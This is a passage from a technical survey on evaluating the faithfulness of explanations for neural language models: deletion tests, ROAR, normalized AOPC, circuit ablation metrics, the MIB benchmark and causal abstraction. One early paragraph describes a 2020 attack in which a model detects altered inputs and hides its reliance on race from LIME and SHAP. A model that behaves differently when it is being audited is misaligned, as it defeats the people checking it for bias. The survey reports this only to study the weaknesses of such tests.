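Using the mask token or blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on short film reviews, the zero vector, which is also the usual baseline for integrated gradients, lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Surprisingly, filling the gaps with suggested words, which produces the most natural text, regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered input is, since a suggested word may be ordinary and still reverse the meaning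 of a review.

A model can also be built to behave differently on complete and incomplete inputs. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP. One part of the attacking model detects whether an input has had features removed. On real inputs, the model bases its output on a sensitive feature such as race, and on altered inputs it uses only harmless features. LIME and SHAP test the model mostly on altered inputs, so their explanations make it appear unbiased. Deletion tests also rely on altered inputs, so they would miss the bias too.

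As a remedy, Yin and colleagues (2022) propose making small adversarial changes to the words' vectors instead of removing words. They reason that the model should be more sensitive to changes in the important words. Lyu and colleagues object that some vectors have many close neighbours and others few, so a change of the same size may leave one vector still resembling a real word but make another unlike any real word.

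### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by retraining. In their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), they

1. rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method;
2. replace the top 10 percent, say, with a constant colour;
3. train a new model from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy;
4. repeat this with larger shares of the pixels, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

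If the method finds the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing random pixels. On three image datasets, several popular methods did no better than random rankings: gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy scores before averaging them, and the other uses their variance.

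When accuracy doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the removed features may have been unimportant or the remaining ones may contain the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation correctly ranks "great" first and "movie" second, and both words are masked, a retrained model can still recognise the review as positive from "liked", so the explanation gets no credit for its correct ranking.

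Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanation after each round of retraining. Once "great" has gone, the new model has to rely on "liked", a faithful method ranks "liked" first, and the next round masks it. They summarise the result as

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(s) - p(s)\bigr)\,ds}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(s) - b(1)\bigr)\,ds},$$

where $s$ is the share of tokens masked, $b(s)$ is the model's performance with random tokens masked and $p(s)$ is its performance with the highest-ranked tokens masked. In practice they mask another 10 percent at a time and approximate the integrals. A score of 100 percent means that performance collapses at once to its level with everything masked, and zero means that the explanation is no better than a random ranking.

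Madsen and colleagues tested attention and three gradient methods on eight datasets, with a BiLSTM and with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They tested attention only on the BiLSTM, because RoBERTa has many attention heads and therefore no one obvious score per word. No method was best for every dataset and model. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9 percent for the BiLSTM and 56.7 percent for RoBERTa, where it was the best method. On the hardest of three artificial question-answering tasks, it scored 25.9 percent for the BiLSTM and −27.9 percent for RoBERTa, though with wide margins of error. Attention was among the best methods for the BiLSTM on seven of the eight datasets, including the diabetes records, where it scored 66.5 percent. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure faithfulness anew for each task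 and model. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and they found the extra computation rarely worthwhile.

Both versions of ROAR test a retrained model instead of the one that someone wanted to explain, a serious limitation that their inventors acknowledge. The retrained classifier may rely on "liked" even if the original relied only on "great", so its use of "liked" is not evidence about the original. Madsen and colleagues therefore say that they measure the faithfulness of a method for an architecture, not for one trained model. This may help a researcher choose a method, but it cannot confirm an explanation of a deployed model's decision.

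Retraining also changes what the test measures, from what a model used to what any model could use to find the correct label. The artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR show the difference. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are not zero, so only four features contain any information about $z$. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other 12 highest, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced the accuracy of a linear model, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence that retraining gives the right verdict.

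But the noise $\eta$ runs through all 16 features, so a linear model that minimises its error also gives weight to the 12 others to cancel the noise. The original model did use them, so deleting them removed information it relied on. The ranking was wrong about which features carry information about the label, but not completely wrong about which ones the model used. Conversely, if a classifier has learned to rely on a word that is useless for the task, a faithful explanation will identify that word. Masking it will not hurt a retrained model's accuracy, so the explanation will gain nothing in ROAR's score for identifying it. This problem falls under Jacovi and Goldberg's third guideline, because ROAR scores the retrained models against correct labels.

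Another difficulty with Recursive ROAR is that it explains the score of the correct label at each step, so the masking can reveal that label. For example, the explanation may rank "bad" highly only in negative reviews, so masking removes the word from those reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The next model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its performance may rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

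*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores, a tendency to favour blurred importance maps. This may be relevant to the original results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels, which a model can often fill in from their neighbours.

### Models trained on incomplete text

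Researchers can train the model once to cope with missing words, rather than retrain it for every test. Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words.

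LIME's comprehensiveness was lower for the models trained on incomplete text than for ordinary models on all five datasets in the main comparison, by between 7 and 16 points on a scale where 100 points is a probability of 1. Hase and colleagues believe that ordinary models are easier to push to extreme confidence with strange inputs, which inflates the scores. Which explanation method scores better can also depend on whether the model has learned to handle missing words. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for the ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME did better for the models trained on incomplete text (27.1 against 31.0).

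*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes a similar proposal, combining this kind of training with the recursive procedure. After fine-tuning the model on masked text, the researcher masks the highest-ranked 10 percent of the tokens, recomputes the explanation for the masked text, masks another 10 percent, and so on. At each step, the researcher separately checks that the masked text still resembles the training data. The explanation counts as faithful if the model performs worse than it does when tokens are masked at random. Apart from the added check, the procedure differs from Recursive ROAR only in that it does not retrain the model, so all the explanations are of the same model.

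This solves the main problem with ROAR, but only for people who can decide how to train their model. It doesn't help explain an existing classifier, because fine-tuning the classifier would produce a different model. Hase and colleagues also admit they cannot guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting weights.

### Scores that depend on the model

Even a perfect ranking can get a low score because of how the model combines its evidence. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this with four toy models that each take four features, all equal to 1, and output 1. They computed the AOPC for every deletion order to find the lowest and highest scores any explanation could get.

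| Toy model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The "or" model behaves like the classifier that needs only "mediocre" or "bad". Deleting $x_1$ changes nothing, because $x_2$ is still present. Deleting $x_2$ as well lowers the output by 0.7. In the best order, the four falls in output are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.60. Deleting $x_1$ alone lowers the "and" model's output by 0.7, so the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

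Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}.$$

A comprehensiveness score of 1 now means the best result that any ranking of the words could achieve, and 0 means the worst. Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order of the words. A seven-word review has 5,040 orders, so for longer texts the paper uses a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

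Real models differ in much the same way as the toy ones. On short customer reviews from Yelp, the upper limit averaged around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which models seemed to have more faithful explanations. On a news dataset, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of models by comprehensiveness was only 0.25. The rankings of explanation methods within each model changed much less, with a tau of at least 0.81 on all five datasets. Comparisons within one model, such as those in ERASER's table, are therefore fairly safe. However, Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that compared raw scores between models.

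The study by Hase and colleagues is one of the 11. Its specially trained models may have scored lower partly because their limits were different, for instance because they had learned to find the label in any of several words. Different limits are a weaker explanation for the reversal between Anchors and LIME, since it comes from comparing methods within each kind of model.

Rescaling takes a lot of computation. With BERT, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The news dataset also needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets did. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs either, because the search for the limits uses the same incomplete texts as the test.

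### Is the test circular?

Lyu and colleagues support their objection that the test makes one explanation method the standard for the others by citing Ju and colleagues (2022), who showed that AOPC reduces to leave-one-out when the number of features is restricted. In the simplest case, the test deletes only the top-ranked word $w$. Its result is $m(x) - m(x \setminus w)$, which is the leave-one-out score of $w$. The explanation that names the word with the highest leave-one-out score must therefore get the highest score on the test, whatever the model does. With the invented figures for "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", that word is "movie".

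When the test deletes several words, leave-one-out may not score best, but a method can still do so by searching for the words that maximise the score. Hase and colleagues deliberately searched this way, first by trying random sets of words, typically with up to 1,000 runs of the model, and keeping the set with the best score. This beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Another search, which improves a set through small changes, had the best sufficiency in all ten and the best comprehensiveness in nine. In many cases the best-scoring sets had negative sufficiency, meaning the model was more confident when given only those words than when given the whole text.

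Hase and colleagues see no harm in optimising the scores in this way, provided the model has learned to handle incomplete text. Whether they are right depends on what the explanation is meant to show. If it is meant to show only that the output would change without certain words, deleting them tests this directly, and a search that finds such words has found a correct explanation. If it is meant to show that the model relied on those words when it processed the complete text, the effect of deletion is only evidence. Because the words were chosen for that effect, the high score adds no further support, and another kind of test is needed to confirm the explanation.

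The charge of circularity fits the results of ERASER, where LIME, the only one of the three methods that removes words, scored best in almost every comparison. But methods that remove words do not always score best. Edin and colleagues compared eight methods, three of which remove words: LIME, leave-one-out and an approximation of SHAP. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, which computes its scores from all the layers and components of the transformer, had the best comprehensiveness for two of their classifiers. The bias towards removal therefore does not decide every comparison, and a good result is more impressive for a method that did not remove words to obtain its scores.

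### From labels to generated text

Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers, where the probability of one label is the obvious score to track. When a model writes a paragraph, the researcher has to choose another score, such as the probability of the model's original answer given the shortened prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers have recently adapted attribution methods to decoder models and to outputs of more than one token.

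Removing words can also be awkward in decoder models, because some have no mask token. Edin and colleagues had this problem with classifiers based on GPT-2, and replaced the deleted words with the end-of-text token. This is hardly a neutral way to represent missing words, because it can put several end-of-text markers in the middle of a review.

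## Disabling parts of the network: the faithfulness of circuits

Deleting words shows which parts of the input a model needs, but not how the network uses them. Mechanistic researchers apply the same idea inside the network. They keep the circuit that supposedly carries out a behaviour, ablate everything else and compare what remains with the whole model. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness, although its closest counterpart among the word-removal tests is sufficiency. The input text stays complete, but researchers must replace the ablated activations with other values, and their choice strongly affects the result.

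### Direct and indirect effects

The approach comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated the internal parts of a language model as mediators, the role aspirin plays in this example.

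They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their measure $y$ is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In their worked example, the probabilities are 3.1 and 22.4 percent, so $y$ is about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises $y$ to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. For an internal part with activation $z$, they then define

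$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1,$$

and average both over many prompts. For the direct effect, the word changes but the part keeps its old activation. For the indirect effect, the word stays the same and only the part's activation changes, as in activation patching. Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but anyone can run a network twice on the same sentence.

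In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads changed the model's behaviour on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns as much as intervening on all 144. The effects of separate interventions also added up to within about 11 percent of the effect of making them together. Both results suggested that researchers could explain a behaviour with a short list of parts.

### The indirect-object circuit

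In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small in this way. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

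The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking for heads that affected it and then for heads that affected those. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, so that they could separate direct effects from indirect ones. They describe the resulting circuit as a three-step algorithm:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
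3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some help detect the repeated name in another way. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers take over the copying when the regular ones are disabled.

To switch off the other heads, Wang and colleagues replaced their activations with averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. Averages from the original kind of sentence would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

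They counted the circuit as 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position. However, they left every MLP intact. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads do not perform it by themselves.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name when only the circuit $C$ is active, and $F(M)$ the same for the full model $M$. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria:

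- *Faithfulness.* $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- *Completeness.* $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- *Minimality.* For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough for a logit difference of 4. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit. But removing $K = C_1$ from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the model's at 4, so the incompleteness score is 4. The minimality criterion must also allow for redundancy. Removing one head of $C_1$ from the combined circuit changes nothing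 while $C_2$ is working, so the test removes $C_2$ first.

GPT-2 has the same kind of redundancy as "mediocre" and "bad" in the film review, so removing an important part can have little effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over.

The 26-head circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. Every head met the minimality criterion, though for some the effect was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference. Completeness was the hardest test. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at once, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But a search for the worst sets found some whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

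Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the more complete 26-head circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

They also used the circuit to find a weakness in the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while a similar sentence about John did not raise it. This supports the explanation without any ablation, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

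### Measuring against a fully ablated model

Wang and colleagues' 87 percent is simply the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Later studies usually also subtract the result for a model with everything ablated:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the measure of behaviour and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated one. Scores can also fall outside this range.

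Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. If the replacement activations come from a sentence with three different names, the fully ablated model gives Mary and John equal logits, so $m(\varnothing) = 0$ and the score is 3/4 = 0.75. If they come from a sentence in which Mary is the giver, the fully ablated model gives John a logit 4 higher than Mary's, so $m(\varnothing) = -4$. If the circuit's logit difference is still 3, its score rises to $(3+4)/(4+4) = 0.875$, although its heads and output are the same.

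The circuit's output would usually change as well, because the ablated parts now push the output toward John. If all contributions added up, the parts outside the circuit would contribute −1 instead of 1. The circuit's result would fall to 2, and the score would return to $(2+4)/(4+4)$, or 0.75. Subtracting the baseline therefore makes the two ablations comparable only under this linearity assumption.

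The measure of behaviour also affects the score. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

where KL measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the full model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the same quantity with every connection ablated. A circuit that put "Mary" well ahead of "John" but gave most of the probability to "the" could have an excellent logit difference and a poor score on this measure. Khadka also checked that high scores did not come merely from keeping enough connections. For seven behaviours, random sets of connections of the same size as the circuits scored 0.00.

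### Choices in the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate:

- the size of the parts, from whole layers to single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average, random noise or an activation from another input;
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only some;
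- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it in a run on another input;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

A node is a part of the network, such as an attention head, and an edge is a connection that carries a node's output to one later node. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each made a different combination of these choices.

They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence tended to give lower scores than replacing them with averages. Averaging the percentages for single prompts gave higher figures than taking a percentage of the averages. Some combinations of these choices put the circuit above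 100 percent or below zero. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, which ablates edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit exaggerated the behaviour.

These choices partly determine which task the circuit has to perform. Averages and activations from similar sentences preserve whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that the next word should be a name. Zeros remove this information, so a circuit has to include the parts that provide it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for studying how the model comes to output a name, and mean ablation for studying how it selects the right one.

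They show the same thing in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge is necessary under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with its value on another input. Both results are correct because they concern different tasks.

Setting activations to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, much as deleting words can give it an unnatural input. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results.

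### Overlap with a known circuit

Testing each edge separately is slow because GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect at once by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient. Researchers had judged such shortcuts partly by whether they found the same parts as a manual search. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) shows that this comparison can be misleading.

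Their clearest case is subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are" rather than "is". The circuits that EAP found were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The other methods they tested all gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, an essential edge for this task. A circuit that lacks one such edge can fail even if it shares most of its parts with a good circuit.

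Hanna and colleagues improved EAP by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. The new method, EAP-IG, matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. On the indirect-object task, however, both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching exceeded 0.8.

They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. One task was to name a city's country, and another was to name a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical sets. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for nodes), mainly because circuits with very low overlap failed on each other's tasks and those with very high overlap succeeded.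 Intermediate levels of overlap predicted faithfulness poorly.

### The MIB benchmark

Having so many choices made methods hard to compare across papers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixed the tasks, models and replacement inputs. The circuit part of the benchmark covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

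Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted the parts that help a model do a task, and others wanted every part that affects it, including those that hurt. MIB has a separate measure for each goal. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges,

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

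A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and penalises circuits that exaggerate the behaviour as well as those that reproduce too little of it. The benchmark computes $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges.

The table shows some of the CMD results, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues did not run the exact method on the largest model because it was too slow.

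| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Gradient scores for whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

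EAP-IG did best on average. Surprisingly, the exact method did badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples. They also suggest that because the method tests each edge by itself, it may not predict the effect of disabling many edges together.

The best CMD scores look almost perfect, but they depend mostly on large circuits, because those with less than 5 percent of the edges account for only a twentieth of the integral. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2 percent of the edges and were perfect from 5 percent upwards, its CMD would still be about 0.035. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, which are much easier to understand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes edges that make little difference. It reports that, in four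 of its five models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2 to 15 percent. MIB's published baselines do not include ACDC.

CPR has a different weakness, which is that a method can raise it by leaving out parts such as the negative name movers. This makes the circuit better at the task but worse as an account of the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team combined the scores of four methods and raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 from 2.30, the best earlier result, to 2.43, so its circuits had, on average, more than twice the full model's logit difference.

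Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect went from positive to negative when the data changed. This method had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of ordinary EAP-IG.

### Variants of the same task

Researchers usually collect examples of a task, average the edge scores over them and report one circuit. This assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the assumption by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes.

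In Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding but only 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from a mix of examples from both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so a high score is not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

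They then made 32 variants of four ordinary tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they checked whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86 and neither did in 7. In one model, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on the first item and 0.27 on the eighth.

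When only one of the two circuits works on both variants, the result is ambiguous, because that circuit may contain the other mechanism or only overlap with it. The seven complete failures are better evidence of different mechanisms. Not every change of wording matters, since these failures occurred only on the indirect-object and entity-binding tasks.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by finding a circuit for each sentence separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task.

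### Variation between runs and prompts

A search can also find different circuits for the same task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each indirect-object sentence. The effects varied widely between sentences, so an average over a limited sample is uncertain. Keeping only the top edges can then turn small differences in the averages into quite different circuits. Approximating the effects with gradients, as faster methods do, adds further error. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

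Some of the variation comes from details unrelated to the model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that altering only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer substantially changed its circuits, and that EAP was sensitive to the names in the prompts. Discovered circuits are still more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42 in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studied one model on one task.

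The same circuit can score very differently on different prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference on a few prompts, and that scores for even the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points. They argue that a circuit's good average may come partly from very high and very low scores cancelling out.

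Wu and colleagues consider most of this harmless. The normalised score divides by the difference between the full and the fully ablated model, which is sometimes close to zero. If that difference is 0.005 and the circuit's is 0.105, the score is 21, although the outputs of the circuit and the full model are only 0.1 apart. In their experiments, the worst scores tended to occur where the full model's effect was very small. This convincingly explains the extreme values, but it is less reassuring about the wide spread among ordinary prompts, where someone who wants to explain a single output still cannot rely on the circuit's average.

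### Reproducing the behaviour and representing the process

A circuit's score measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's output, which is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness as the surveys define it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, defining faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process and describing their own measurements as the fidelity of ablated models.

A circuit's fidelity is still better evidence than that of a separate rule list, such as the one that matched the film-review classifier without using the actor's name. A circuit consists of the model's own parts with their trained weights, so the network can compute whatever the circuit computes. But the full model may not normally compute the output that way, since ablation can activate backup heads that otherwise do little. Researchers can check whether a high score identifies the true circuit only in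 models whose workings they already know. Completeness is closer to the surveys' definition because it compares the circuit and the model under many interventions, but few studies measure it, since the number of subsets to test grows exponentially.

The score also does not show whether researchers are right about what each part does. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to support the label "name mover". They calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They had less evidence for some other labels. The circuit would still recover 87 percent of the logit difference if every label were wrong, so testing the three-step algorithm requires other methods, such as causal scrubbing.

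## Testing a stated algorithm or set of features against the network

To test what the parts of a circuit compute, researchers have to state an algorithm precisely enough to predict the network's output after they change an intermediate value. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always produce the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) equates this relation with faithful interpretation and cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the term.

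### Swapping an intermediate value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $a + b$, stores it at some location $L$, and then adds $c$. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at $L$.
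2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), where it normally outputs 6, but overwrite $L$ with the saved activations.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. It now has 4 + 5 instead of 1 + 2 and still adds 3, so it predicts 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes for this pair of inputs. This procedure is activation patching, which researchers in this area call an interchange intervention. Here the algorithm predicts an exact output, whereas circuit studies usually measure only how far the output moves.

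This pair is a weak test because each number in one input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the other. If $L$ stored $b + c$, the network would output 1 + 5 + 6, also 12. Running the network on (1, 2, 3) with $L$'s value taken from (4, 6, 9) is more informative. The network then outputs 13 if $L$ stores $a + b$, 16 if it stores $b + c$, and 9 if it stores only $a$. The definition therefore requires agreement on every ordered pair of inputs, which for this network means a million pairs.

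Real networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{x,\,x' \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)\bigr].$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on $x$ when the activations at location $L$ are replaced with those from $x'$, and $A_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's output on $x$ when variable $V$ is set to the value it takes on $x'$. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as its measure of faithfulness.

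The measure can make a hypothesis look better than it is, because some swaps are predicted to leave the output unchanged, and a location the network does not use will pass all of those. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore reported a set of successful examples only if at least one swap within it was predicted to change the output. They studied a BERT model that classified, with 88 percent accuracy, how pairs of sentences with words like "every" and "no" were logically related. Each test's hypothesis was that the model first computes how two matching phrases are related and then uses the result. They tried swaps between all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap produced the predicted output. For almost every phrase they found a sizeable set in BERT, and much smaller ones in a recurrent network that was only 46 percent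 accurate. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

Because the researchers picked these sets by their results, the experiment shows that the algorithm fits BERT on some inputs but gives no way to tell in advance which ones.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the general theory, treats LIME's fidelity as a special case in which the algorithm has only an input and an output. Fidelity is therefore the weakest test in this family, and each intermediate variable adds further ways for the algorithm to fail.

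### Distributed alignment search

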